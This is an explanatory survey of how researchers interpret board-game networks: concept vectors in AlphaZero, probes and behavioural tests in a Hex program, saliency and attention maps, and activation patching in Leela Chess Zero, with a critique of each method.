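For the novelty test, Schut and colleagues passed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from human games through the network, then counted the independent directions in the activations. In the last layer before the heads, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 directions and human games 7,857. At the input, AlphaZero's games produced 728 and human games 730, so greater variety on the board does not explain the difference.

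They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set of games. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Together, the two filters kept fewer than 2% of the original vectors.

The novelty score measures how well the vector fits two collections of games. A grandmaster could already understand an idea that is rare in the human collection. Schut and colleagues had to test the concepts on people to find out whether they were useful to strong players.

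### The grandmaster study

Four leading grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked through puzzles on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first chose moves without help, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's comments did not show faulty reasoning.

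| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to a square it could have reached immediately. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to that square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying and two of the four new ones afterwards.

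All four players improved, but each was tested on few puzzles. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles at each stage for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. If those counts are right, the group's correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52, and the fourth player solved just one more puzzle than before.

The study also had no comparison group. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have become better at guessing AlphaZero's moves without learning the particular concepts. A stronger test would give each player new puzzles for some concepts they had studied and some they had not, and would swap the two sets between players. A larger improvement on the studied concepts would be evidence that the players had learned what the vectors represent.

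## Comparing what a network represents with what it can do: Hex

A probe can show that a concept is readable from a network's activations, but not that the program uses it to choose moves. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues studied nine concepts in an AlphaZero-style Hex program. They trained probes to detect each concept and built positions to test whether the program could play it, using the same checkpoints for both tests.

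### The program and its checkpoints

For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) had trained many small Hex programs to study how playing strength grows with computing power. Lovering and colleagues chose the strongest one for the 9×9 board, which uses a network with 8 layers of 512 neurons and searches 64 nodes per move. They repeated the main analyses on three other networks of different shapes.

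The swap rule in Hex lets the second player take over the opening move. Without it, the first player can always win with perfect play. When playing first, the chosen program won 92% of its games against MoHex, a program that can play perfectly on boards of this size. It therefore lost from a winning position in about one game in twelve.

Lovering and colleagues report 21 checkpoints in the main text of their study but list 20 in the supplement. Jones spaced the checkpoints exponentially, so each had used a fixed multiple of the computing power used by the one before. If that multiple were 1.5, the tenth of 20 checkpoints would have used about 2% of the final total. When Lovering and colleagues write that something happened halfway through training, they mean halfway through the checkpoints, when most of the computing was still to come.

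### Nine concepts from a strategy guide

Most of the concepts are templates. Seymour's strategy guide *Hex* defines a template as a pattern of stones and surrounding empty cells that stays connected even if the opponent moves first.

| Group | Concepts | Why they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span | The opponent cannot separate the stones |
| Edge | Two edge templates, counted as one concept | The opponent cannot cut a stone off from the edge |
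| Ladder | Bottleneck, escape | They help decide who wins a race along an edge |
| Negative | Dead cells, captured cells | Playing there is normally a wasted move |

The simplest edge template is a stone on the second row with two empty cells between it and the edge. It works like a bridge, with the edge in place of the second stone.

A ladder starts when an attacker on the second row threatens to reach the edge and the defender blocks on the first row. The attacker moves one cell along and makes the same threat, and the defender has to block again. If this continues to the end of the row, the defender wins, because the blocking stones have formed a chain along the edge. But if the attacker already has a stone further along, called a ladder escape, the ladder reaches it and the attacker connects to the edge. A bottleneck is a formation from which ladders often begin.

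A dead cell is one whose colour cannot affect who wins, however the players fill the rest of the board. Captured cells usually come in pairs. If the opponent plays on one, the owner can reply on the other, which makes the opponent's new stone dead. Both cells can therefore be treated as if they already held the owner's stones.

### Probes and scrambled boards

Lovering and colleagues generated about 2,500 boards for each concept, some with the concept and some without. They used about 2,000 to train a linear probe on each layer and about 500 to test it.

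As a control, they applied the same random rearrangement of the cells to every board, so a stone on d5, for example, might always end up on h2. The scrambled boards contain the same information as the originals, but a bridge becomes a scattered set of stones with no meaning in Hex. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real boards minus its accuracy on the scrambled ones, in percentage points.

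The idea comes from research on language. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label that a probe could learn only by memorising it. They then compared two probes that identified parts of speech:

| Probe | Real task | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

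The two look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer seems to hold more information. In the language model that Hewitt and Liang studied, linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but their selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4).

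The control in Hex differs in that it rearranges the input and leaves the labels alone. It suits this network particularly well because every neuron in the first layer receives input from every cell, and nothing in the design indicates which cells touch. Real and scrambled boards should therefore be about equally hard for an untrained network, and selectivity should be close to zero. If selectivity rises during training, the network has learned something about real Hex patterns.

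However, scrambled boards are also unlike those the network was trained on, which alone could make its activations less useful to a probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises the related objection that the original method's random labels create a task that is unlike natural language and that a pure memoriser does best. A fairer control for Hex might use patterns that are as common in real games as bridges but have no strategic value.

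### Building a test for the bridge

To test whether the program can use a bridge, Lovering and colleagues needed positions where only the right reply wins. The example below follows their method, on a board with columns a to i and rows 1 to 9. Black has to connect column a to column i, and White has to connect row 1 to row 9.

1. Place a bridge at a random location. Here Black has stones on c6 and e5, and the two cells between them, d5 and d6, are empty. These two cells also touch each other.
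2. Connect both ends of the bridge to Black's edges, with stones on a6 and b6 on one side and f5, g5, h5 and i5 on the other.
3. Connect White's stones to White's edges, with one chain from d1 to d4 and another from d7 to d9.
4. Add random stones of both colours elsewhere, keeping the numbers consistent with a legal game.
5. Let White play d5, and ask the program for Black's move.

If Black plays d6, the chain from a6 to i5 is complete and Black wins. If Black plays anywhere else, White takes d6 and has an unbroken chain from d1 to d9. After White's d5, and before step 4 adds the random stones, Black has 65 legal moves, so a player choosing at random would pass the test less than 2% of the time.

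Lovering and colleagues used 100 boards for each concept and repeated the tests with three random seeds. The larger templates have more cells where the opponent can intrude, each with its own set of correct replies.

The third step makes the test much stricter. When the researchers left it out, the program passed less often, because on some boards Black could ignore the intrusion and still win by a longer route. A failure on such a board is weak evidence about whether the program has learned the bridge.

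### What improved, and in what order

The program began to pass the tests for the seven positive concepts about halfway through the checkpoints. Its playing strength rose over the same period. Moves chosen with search improved before moves chosen by the policy head alone did.

Lovering and colleagues found an even earlier sign of progress in the scores the search gave to moves. Scores for the correct move that were more than one standard deviation above the average for all moves became more common before the program regularly chose that move. In an online summary of the study, Lovering describes this as "pre-conceptual" information that becomes usable about 60% of the way through training.

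For most concepts, performance on the behavioural tests started to improve before probe accuracy did, and both levelled off near the end of training. The ladder concepts were exceptions, which probes detected easily, perhaps because ladders occur along the edges and so have fewer possible arrangements.

The researchers also tested whether the network had learned the shape of the board by measuring how similar the first-layer weights were for every pair of cells. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours on the board. This measure also began to improve about halfway, but only after the first gains on the behavioural tests. The network apparently did not need a complete map of the board, at least in this form, to begin using the concepts.

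Lovering and colleagues call a concept short-term if using it is enough to win the game, as in the bridge test above, and long-term otherwise. The same template can be either, depending on the stones around it. Probes detected short-term concepts best in the final layers and long-term ones best in the middle layers.

This makes sense because the final layers have to produce a move and an evaluation, and an immediately winning template affects both. But if most boards with a short-term template are wins for its owner and most boards without one are not, a probe on the last layer could score well by detecting the win rather than the template. Testing the probe on boards won in some other way would help to show which it detects. Lovering and colleagues see a similar pattern in chess. AlphaZero's probe scores for checkmate threats do rise through the layers, but those for threats in general peak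 early.

### Does the search find the concepts first?

Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds a concept first and the network then learns it. Training could cause this. If the search often finds d6 when the policy head does not, training will raise the policy head's probability for d6.

The search keeps no information from one checkpoint to the next. It uses the same rules and the same 64 nodes each time, so if it passes more tests at a later checkpoint, the network must have changed. "The search discovers concepts first" therefore cannot mean that the search found them without help from the network's learning.

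A more careful version of the claim is that the search can turn a small improvement in the network into a correct move. In the bridge test, the search only has to try d6 once, because that move ends the game and returns an exact result of +1, so it can succeed without recognising the bridge. With 64 nodes and perhaps 50 legal moves, whether it tries d6 depends heavily on the policy head's probabilities. A rise in the probability of d6 from 1% to 4%, for instance, might be enough for the search to try the move and then choose it, even though the policy head alone would still rank another move higher.

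When a win is further away, the value head could play the same role. It might learn to recognise that a completed chain across the middle of the board is strong before any layer clearly marks the unfinished bridge. The search would then find the right move by evaluating the position that move leads to. The probe would miss this knowledge because it tests for the unfinished bridge.

Researchers could separate these explanations by running two altered versions of the search at every checkpoint. The first would keep the value head but give all moves equal priors. The second would keep the priors but score every unfinished position as 0. If only the first version kept passing the tests, the improvement would come mainly from the value head, whereas if only the second did, it would come from the priors and the wins that the search reaches.

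Testing whether the network needs to copy the search's replies to learn the bridge concept would require new training runs. One group of networks could train normally, while in another the policy head would never train on positions with an attacked bridge. If the probes began to detect bridges at the same time in both groups, copying those replies would not be necessary for learning the concept.

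### How firm is the order?

Lovering and colleagues count a measure as having started to improve once it has risen by 5%. On a behavioural test with 100 boards, that is about five boards, so chance could shift the measured start of improvement by a checkpoint or two. Averaging over three seeds reduces this risk.

The scale of each measure also affects which one seems to improve first. Suppose the score on a behavioural test rises from 0% to 100% and probe accuracy rises from 70% to 95%. If the threshold is a rise of five percentage points, the test score reaches it after a twentieth of its rise and probe accuracy after a fifth. The test score would seem to improve first even if the two curves had the same shape. Comparing the checkpoints at which each measure has covered half of its own rise would avoid this problem and be less sensitive to noise. Since both measures levelled off at around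 the same time, the evidence for the order comes mostly from the start of the curves.

The boards are another weakness, because chains that run straight to the edges among randomly scattered stones are rare in real games and the network may evaluate them badly. A checkpoint could answer most attacks on bridges in its own games and still fail on these boards. To check this, researchers could collect positions from self-play games in which a player has just attacked a bridge, and keep only those where a strong solver finds a single winning reply.

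Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that the program might pass by using a feature that all the tests share. In the bridge example, d6 completes Black's chain and also blocks White's. A network that had learned only to fill the last gap in a chain would pass the bridge test, and the same skill would help with other templates. This could explain why scores on several tests began to rise together.

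A useful additional test would be a position with two black stones in a bridge and two more in a similar arrangement that White can already cut. White is attacking neither pair, and Black can make one move. A player who understands bridges should strengthen the weak connection rather than the bridge. Filling gaps would not be enough to pass, because both connections have gaps.

The study also has no causal experiment, so the program could be defending bridges using information other than what the probes detect. To connect the two findings, researchers would have to change the activations that the probe reads and see whether the program's move changes.

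### Why the program still plays on dead cells

For the two negative concepts, the program had to avoid filling dead or captured cells. Lovering and colleagues started from a board containing such cells and let the program play both sides to the end of the game. It failed the test if it ever filled one of them. It improved during training, but the final checkpoint still failed about 25% of these tests.

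If a game continues for 20 moves and each move has a 1.4% chance of landing on one of the marked cells, the program will fail about a quarter of the tests. Failing that many therefore does not mean that a quarter of its moves were pointless.

Even these failures may not mean that the network lacks the relevant knowledge, because neither the reward nor the loss function favours a quicker win. A player whose stones are connected to both edges by templates can waste a move and still win, since templates guarantee the connection even when the opponent moves first. The losing side has no reason to avoid dead cells either, because every move loses against correct play.

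The study's supplement gives two examples. In one, Black could win at once, but the search usually chose a move that created a bridge and won a turn later. In the other, Black had three bridges that together guaranteed a win, and six moves that would help complete the chain. The search gave most moves a value above 0.98, including ones that didn't help complete it. In 49 of 100 continuations from this position, the program took more moves than it needed. MoHex avoids this because its developers programmed it to finish a won game by the shortest route.

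For captured cells, the test may even penalise correct play. Seymour notes one exception to the advice never to play on captured cells. If the opponent refuses to resign, the winner may have to fill them to complete the chain. The program plays every test game to the end, so this can happen.

Positions where the result is still in doubt would better test whether the program recognises dead cells. Playing on a dead cell is equivalent to passing, which loses immediately in a position like the bridge test. If the program avoided dead cells in such positions but filled them in games that were already decided, indifference would explain the filling better than a failure to recognise dead cells.

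The value head can be used to check this more directly. In an undecided position with two dead cells, we place a black stone on one and a white stone on the other, then swap their colours. The swap keeps the number of stones the same and cannot affect who wins. If v moves from 0.10 to 0.11, the network treats the cells as nearly irrelevant, regardless of what it does with them at the end of a game, but if v jumps to 0.40, the network has not learned that they are dead.

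### Comparing the timing with chess

In AlphaZero's chess training, many concepts became easier to probe from about step 32,000, around the time the policy head settled on its main openings. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network first learns the value of the pieces, then acquires basic opening knowledge in a short burst and refines it over hundreds of thousands of steps. They do not report a stage where play improved clearly before probe accuracy did.

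This need not contradict the Hex results. The chess opening preferences were measured on the policy head without search, while the earliest improvement in Hex was in moves chosen with search. An opening preference is also a much less specific test than the reply to an attacked bridge, because it can depend on many concepts.

A lag between search and network could also be too short to see in the chess data. By step 25,000, the program had loaded new weights into its self-play games 25 times. If the network needed two or three updates to learn what the search had found, the delay would be only 2,000 or 3,000 steps.

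The change also seems to come much later in Hex, about halfway through training compared with 3% of the way through in chess, but most of this difference could come from how the checkpoints are spaced. If the chess checkpoints were spaced exponentially from step 1,000 to step 1,000,000, the middle checkpoint would fall at about step 32,000, which is about 3% of the way through training.

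## Importance maps and attention maps on the board

An importance map, or saliency map, colours each square of the board by how much the piece there affects the network's output, and the reader looks for a pattern in the colours. Making one requires only a network and a position, whereas probes and behavioural tests require a researcher to choose a concept in advance.

### Removing one piece at a time

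The usual way to make such a map is perturbation. The researcher removes a piece, runs the network again and records the change:

S(f) = v(s) - v(s′)

Here s is the original position, and s′ is the same position with the same player to move but without the piece on square f. If v is 0.30 and removing a knight lowers it to -0.25, the knight's square scores 0.55. Removing an enemy piece usually raises v, so its square gets a negative score. Many maps, however, show only the size of the change.

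This formula measures what a piece contributes to the whole position, which may have little to do with the move the program chose. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess example in which White moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen, and a white knight protects the bishop. White's queen plays no part in the plan, but removing it makes White's position far worse, so a map of value differences highlights it.

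Their method scores each piece for one chosen move, â. It uses Q(s, a), the estimated value of playing move a in position s, and turns these values into shares:

P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The drop in this share when the piece is removed, Δp = P(s, â) - P(s′, â), measures how specific the effect is to the chosen move. If every move loses the same amount of value, Δp is 0.

A piece can also change the share by making some other move better or worse. To reduce the score of such pieces, Puri and colleagues leave out the chosen move, calculate the shares of the remaining moves before and after the removal, and measure how far the two sets differ with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D. This is 0 when the sets are identical and grows as they move apart. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and K, which is low if either one is low:

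K = 1 / (1 + D)

S(f) = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

In this invented example there are only three legal moves:

| Piece removed | Q of chosen move | Q of the other two | Δp | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 and 1 | | | |
| Own queen | 1 | -1 and -1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Own knight | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Enemy pawn | 3 | 3 and 1 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The queen disappears from the map and the knight stands out, as intended. The pawn only affects one of the moves that the program rejected, yet it keeps most of its score. Without the penalty, the pawn would have scored 0.48.

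The result also depends on the scale of Q. If there are 30 legal moves, and the chosen move has a value of 0.5 while all the others have a value of 0, the chosen move's share is only 5.4%. If removing a piece lowers that move's value to 0, its share falls to 3.3%. A map made directly from values between -1 and +1 would be almost blank unless the researcher multiplied them by a constant, and the map would then depend on that constant.

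### Do the maps help chess players?

Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players rated between 1600 and 2000. The players tried to solve 15 puzzles, each with no map or with a map from one of three methods. The method by Greydanus and colleagues uses squared changes in the network's outputs, and the one by Iyer and colleagues uses the change in Q for the chosen move.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
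|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| Puri and colleagues | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

According to the paper's text, the maps of Iyer and colleagues are marginally better than no map. These figures contradict that, and if they are right, a poor map is worse than no map.

The study measures how useful a map is as a hint. A map for the correct move tends to highlight the pieces involved, which reveals part of the answer. The map could therefore help a player even if it doesn't accurately describe how the program evaluated the position.

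In a second test, three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and the maps matched the majority's choices well, with an AUC of 0.92. This test has a similar limit, because if a program found the right move for an unusual reason, an accurate map would differ from the experts' choices. The chess maps in both tests also came from Stockfish 10, which combines a handmade evaluation with search, so the results are weak evidence about self-play networks. The paper gives only a few examples from such networks, including one from the Go program MiniGo.

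### Three ways to edit a corner

In Othello, a researcher can remove the disc in a corner, flip it, or swap it with an opposing disc elsewhere. In an invented example, Black holds A1 and the network's estimate for Black is 0.50.

| Edit | What it measures | New estimate | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty A1 | Holding the corner compared with leaving it open | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Flip A1 to white | Black owning the corner compared with White owning it | -0.35 | 0.85 |
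| Swap A1 with a white disc in the centre | Having the black disc in the corner rather than in the centre | -0.25 | 0.75 |

The drop from emptying A1 could be small because Black can retake the corner immediately. A map made by emptying squares would then show A1 as unimportant, while a map made by flipping discs would show it as decisive. Both would be correct, so each map should be labelled with the edit used. Swapping keeps the disc count the same, unlike flipping, but it also changes the centre, so part of the drop comes from the central square.

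Some of these boards could never arise in a game, which makes the network's estimates less reliable. Suppose Black has discs on A1 and A2, and B1 and B2 are empty. If the researcher flips A1 to white, the board becomes impossible, because White could only have taken the corner by flipping A2, which would then have stayed white for the rest of the game. Emptying A1 instead leaves a possible arrangement around the corner. Emptying any of the four central squares always creates an impossible board, because those squares are occupied from the start.

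Removing pieces also cannot measure the importance of an empty square. A disc on B2 is dangerous because A1 is open, but a map made this way leaves A1 blank. Puri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding pieces. Removal also cannot score a king in chess, because every legal position must include both kings. The method in *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* can score a king by moving it to another square, and it performed about as well as existing methods on 102 puzzles.

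Single edits can also miss pieces that do the same job. If two pieces guard against the same checkmate, removing either one changes nothing and both score 0, although losing both would lose the game. Shapley value sampling avoids this by starting from an empty board, adding the pieces in many random orders and averaging the change each one makes. If v is -1 with neither guard and 0 with at least one, each guard scores 0.5. The drawback is that the network has to evaluate many boards with hardly any pieces.

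Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, object that even a single edit can change the nature of a chess position. They instead train a mask that hides as many pieces as possible, together with a network that learns to reproduce a Leela Chess Zero network's move probabilities from the remaining pieces. They argue that the hidden pieces cannot have influenced the result. But the mask is computed from the full board, so the choice of which pieces to show could carry information about the hidden ones. The mask also shows which pieces the copy uses, and the original network may rely on different ones.

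### Attention maps in Go and Hex

A transformer has a built-in source of maps. In a board-game transformer, each square or point on the board is usually a token, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. An attention head computes three new lists from each token: a query q, a key k and a content list u. The attention weight that token i gives to token j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

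where d is the length of the lists and the sum runs over every token m. The weights from token i add up to 1, and the head passes it the weighted sum Σ αᵢⱼuⱼ. An attention map picks one point i and colours every point j by αᵢⱼ.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, made such maps from ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional blocks, which combine information from nearby points, with transformer blocks, which can connect any two points directly. They describe three maps for Go:

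- In one, the highlighted points are white stones across the board that survive to the end of the game.
- Another gives high weights to the open centre, which neither player has surrounded, and low weights to three areas that one player already surrounds.
- The third concerns a ladder. It highlights three threatened black stones and the distant black stone that they can reach to escape.

In Hex, one map highlights only the stones that form Black's winning connection. Another matches a virtual connection, a link that a bridge or other template guarantees.

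These are selected examples. The Go maps come from two chosen games, and each shows one head and one starting point. The network has three transformer blocks with four heads each, and a Go board has 361 points, so every position produces 12 × 361, or 4,332, maps. Some of them could resemble a Go concept by chance. Ju and colleagues also rescaled the weights in each map to run from 0 to 1, so a map whose weights all lay between 0.002 and 0.004, close to the uniform value of 1/361, would still show a strong contrast.

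The ResTNet paper does not report how often the pictured attention head highlights living stones in other games, or whether changing the head's weights affects the network's output. A probe of ResTNet predicted with 80.01% accuracy whether a ladder would succeed, compared with 59.15% for a purely convolutional network. An adversarial program that exploits misjudged rings of stones beat ResTNet in 23.91% of games and the convolutional network in 70.44%. These results are good reasons to think that the transformer blocks help with patterns that span the board, but they don't link the improvement to the heads in the pictures.

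The 19×19 Go network also learned from a million human games, not from self-play. Only the Hex maps come from a self-play network.

### What an attention weight leaves out

A large attention weight can have a small effect. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2, and the relevant number in their content lists is 0.1 for the first and 2.0 for the second. The first contributes 0.08 and the second 0.40, five times as much. Later layers may also not use the result at all.

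A token can also contain information about more than the stone on its point. ResTNet's first transformer block comes after three convolutional blocks with two layers each. If each layer combines a point with its immediate neighbours, as in AlphaZero, a token can by then include information from a 13×13 area. A high weight on a living stone could therefore reflect something several points away.

Researchers have debated the same issue in language models. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that these alternatives do not make the learned weights meaningless, because attention is trained together with the rest of the model. They also argued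 that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation.

The reply leaves attention maps a modest role in studying board games. They show where information could have come from, which helps in choosing what to test. To test whether that information matters, researchers can switch off the attention head and check whether the network's output changes.

### Maps of AlphaZero's activations

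McGrath and colleagues made two other kinds of map from AlphaZero's chess network. The first comes from the non-negative matrix factorisation described earlier. They treated the 256 activations at each square as one row of a large table, Z, with rows from 10,000 positions, and looked for two smaller tables such that

Z ≈ ΩF

F contains the block's 36 factors, and Ω gives the amount of each factor at each square. No entry can be negative, so factors can only add to one another. Plotting the amounts of one factor in a position gives an 8×8 map.

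Some of these maps have a clear chess meaning. One factor in the first block marks squares that a player's pieces can reach by moving up to three squares diagonally towards the upper right. Later blocks extend the range. Another factor seems to mark good moves, with a high value on a square where the player can capture an undefended queen. Most factors in the later blocks may be hard to explain because 36 factors is the wrong number for those blocks, or because the activations at a square no longer describe that square, since nothing in the training forces them to.

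The published maps use 50 randomly selected positions, so readers can check an interpretation on examples that were not picked to support it. McGrath and colleagues still consider an interpretation definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input.

Their other maps show which pieces tend to be present when one activation is high. For an activation z and an input x, which is 1 if a certain piece is on a certain square and 0 otherwise, they calculated the covariance

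cov(z, x) = E[zx] - E[z]E[x]

where E is the average over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. Suppose z averages 2.0 when a bishop is on e4 and 0.5 when it isn't. If the bishop is there in 10% of positions, the covariance is 0.135. If it is there in 1%, the covariance is about 0.015, although the difference in activation is the same. Rare pieces therefore look faint on the map even when the activation responds strongly to them.

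These maps can also highlight pieces that an activation cannot detect. One activation in the first layer responds to pieces on d3, e3 and f3 with empty squares in front of them. It receives information only from the squares around e4, but its map also shows rooks on a1 and a8. The rooks appear because the pattern is common in openings, when they have usually not moved. In later layers, an activation can depend on the whole board, so such coincidences are much harder to recognise.

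### Tests that a map should pass

A map meant to show what a network learned should change when the trained weights are replaced with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on image classifiers, randomizing the weights layer by layer from the output back to the input. Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input, changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients, gave almost the same maps however much of the network was random.

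They also trained classifiers on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise their examples. Some methods still produced plausible maps. One reason is that several methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the object's outline survives whatever the weights are. Numerical comparisons often revealed the problem when looking at the pictures could not. After randomisation, for instance, one group of maps still showed the outline of a bird, while the correlation between the signed scores fell to about zero.

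This mistake is easy to make with board positions because most of the inputs are zero. Multiplying by the input colours only the occupied squares, even for an untrained network. A fair comparison should therefore use only those squares and keep the signs. For a self-play network, the equivalent of the shuffled-label test would be to train a value head on the same positions with the game results shuffled.

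Failing this test counts only against the method tested, not against importance maps in general. Some similarity can also be legitimate. In an endgame with only four pieces, even unrelated maps can rank the pieces in the same order by chance, so the test needs positions with many pieces.

A map should also predict what happens when the position is actually changed. Pálsson tested seven methods on Breakthrough, a game in which two sides race to get a piece across the board. The network had learned from 630,000 self-play games on a 5×6 board. Starting from 10,000 positions, he removed the piece that a method ranked highest or lowest for the player to move, then let the program play on. This table shows four of the methods, for positions that the network considered even. When no piece was removed, the player to move won 51% of these games.

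| Method | Wins after removing the highest-ranked piece | Wins after removing the lowest-ranked piece |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one piece at a time | 31% | 46% |
| LIME (a simple model fitted to many edited boards) | 34% | 55% |
| Shapley value sampling | 38% | 58% |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 49% | 52% |

Removing one piece at a time was best at finding the most important piece but poor at identifying a dispensable one. LIME and Shapley value sampling, which consider combinations of pieces, did better when Pálsson kept removing the lowest-ranked pieces. They also gave higher scores to the piece that would win the game four moves later, counting both sides' moves. The gradient method barely distinguished important pieces from unimportant ones, possibly because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, while a piece is either present or absent.

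These results show that some saliency maps do predict how the program's results will change, which answers the broadest criticism of such maps. They don't justify inferring a concept from a map's colours. Pálsson cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people used saliency maps to judge how important a concept was to an image classifier. They were right only 52% of the time but felt very confident.

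To connect maps to concepts more reliably, he trained another model to predict a piece's score from features such as its row and whether another piece supported it. When the scores came from Shapley value sampling, the row had by far the largest effect. This makes sense because the game is a race across the board, and the pattern comes from many positions rather than one striking map.

### Comparing maps across checkpoints

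Every checkpoint should receive the same positions with the same edits. With the method of Puri and colleagues, the researcher must also use the same move for every checkpoint. Otherwise, an early map might explain a corner move and a late one a central move, and the maps would differ even if the network's evaluation of each move had not changed.

Rescaling each map separately can hide changes between checkpoints. Suppose flipping a disc has an average effect of 0.10 in a corner and 0.05 in the centre at an early checkpoint, and 0.30 in both at a late one. If each map is scaled to a maximum of 1, the corner looks equally important at both checkpoints, although its effect has tripled. As with fitted weights, researchers should report both the original scores and the ratio between squares.

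Comparing activation maps or attention maps across checkpoints or runs needs further care. Factors fitted separately at two checkpoints may divide the same activations differently, so factor 7 in one fit need not correspond to factor 7 in the other. Fitting one set of factors to the activations from all checkpoints would avoid this, but that set might describe the early networks poorly. An attention head keeps its place in the network during a run, but its role may change. Head 3 in one run has no particular relation to head 3 in another.

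No published study appears to have followed saliency or attention maps through the training of a self-play board-game network in this way. McGrath and colleagues made their factor and covariance maps only from the fully trained AlphaZero. OLIVAW's maps cover several generations, but they show where crucial moves fell in games, not how much each square affected the network's output.

The experiment would take little compute. Flipping each of 30 discs in 1,000 Othello positions at 20 checkpoints takes 600,000 runs of the network, fewer than OLIVAW needed for 100 self-play games at 400 simulations per move. In chess, the Leela project has published checkpoints from networks with the same design as AlphaZero. Hammersborg and Strümke probed 12 of these checkpoints for concepts such as checkmate threats and found results similar to those for AlphaZero.

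## Changing the network's internals to test what it uses

Researchers test whether a network uses the information that a probe detects by changing some of the network's activations and checking whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes activation patching as overwriting activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero.

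### One position, step by step

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) give an example from Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network they studied is a 15-layer transformer with a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. In the example, White's only winning move is a knight check on g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the file in front of the black king. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate, on the third move counting both sides.

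To test whether the network uses information stored on h4 when it chooses the knight move, the researchers follow these steps:

1. Run the network on the position and record p, the probability of the knight move.
2. Alter the board so that the combination fails. Here the altered board has a piece on h6, which would block the rook's check. Run the network on this board and save all the activations.
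3. Run the network on the original board again, but after one layer, such as layer 10, replace the 768 activations on h4 with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the new probability.
5. Repeat for every square and every layer.

They measure the effect as the fall in the log odds of the move, log(p / (1 - p)), where p is the move's probability. A fall of 1.88, for instance, lowers that probability from 50% to 13%.

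The square h4 is empty on both boards, so if its activations differ, earlier layers must have brought in information about h6. If replacing those activations lowers the probability of the knight move, later layers must have been using that information.

A probe cannot show which activations a network uses. Suppose two activations both equal 1 when a king is in danger and 0 when it is safe, and the value head's output depends only on the first. A probe could predict the danger perfectly from either one. But if a researcher takes a position where the king is in danger and replaces one activation with the 0 from a position where the king is safe, the evaluation changes only if the replaced activation is the first.

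Patching detects only what differs between the two boards. If the altered board had an extra pawn in a far corner, the activations on h4 might hardly change, and replacing them would then have little effect even if h4 was important.

### Evidence of look-ahead in Leela

This Leela network was trained by supervised learning on searches produced by an earlier Leela network, rather than on its own games. Its training targets were therefore the same kind as AlphaZero's. Jenner and colleagues also trained it a little further so that it needed only the current position, not the previous ones. Because the results describe one finished network, they cannot show when any ability appeared.

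They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess and looked for ones that seemed to require calculation. They kept a puzzle only if a much smaller Leela network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of no more than 10%, the large network gave each at least 50%, and the small network gave the opponent's reply a fairly high probability. About 22,500 puzzles remained. For each one, they chose an altered board that changed the large network's preferred move but barely affected the small network's output.

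| Change to the network | Fall in the log odds of the right move |
|---|---|
| Patch the square the third move lands on, after layer 10 | 1.88 on average |
| Patch whichever other square matters most, after layer 10 | 0.55 on average |
| Set one attention weight to zero in head 12 of layer 12 | More than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles |
| Block attention to the third move's square in heads that match the moving piece | At least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles |

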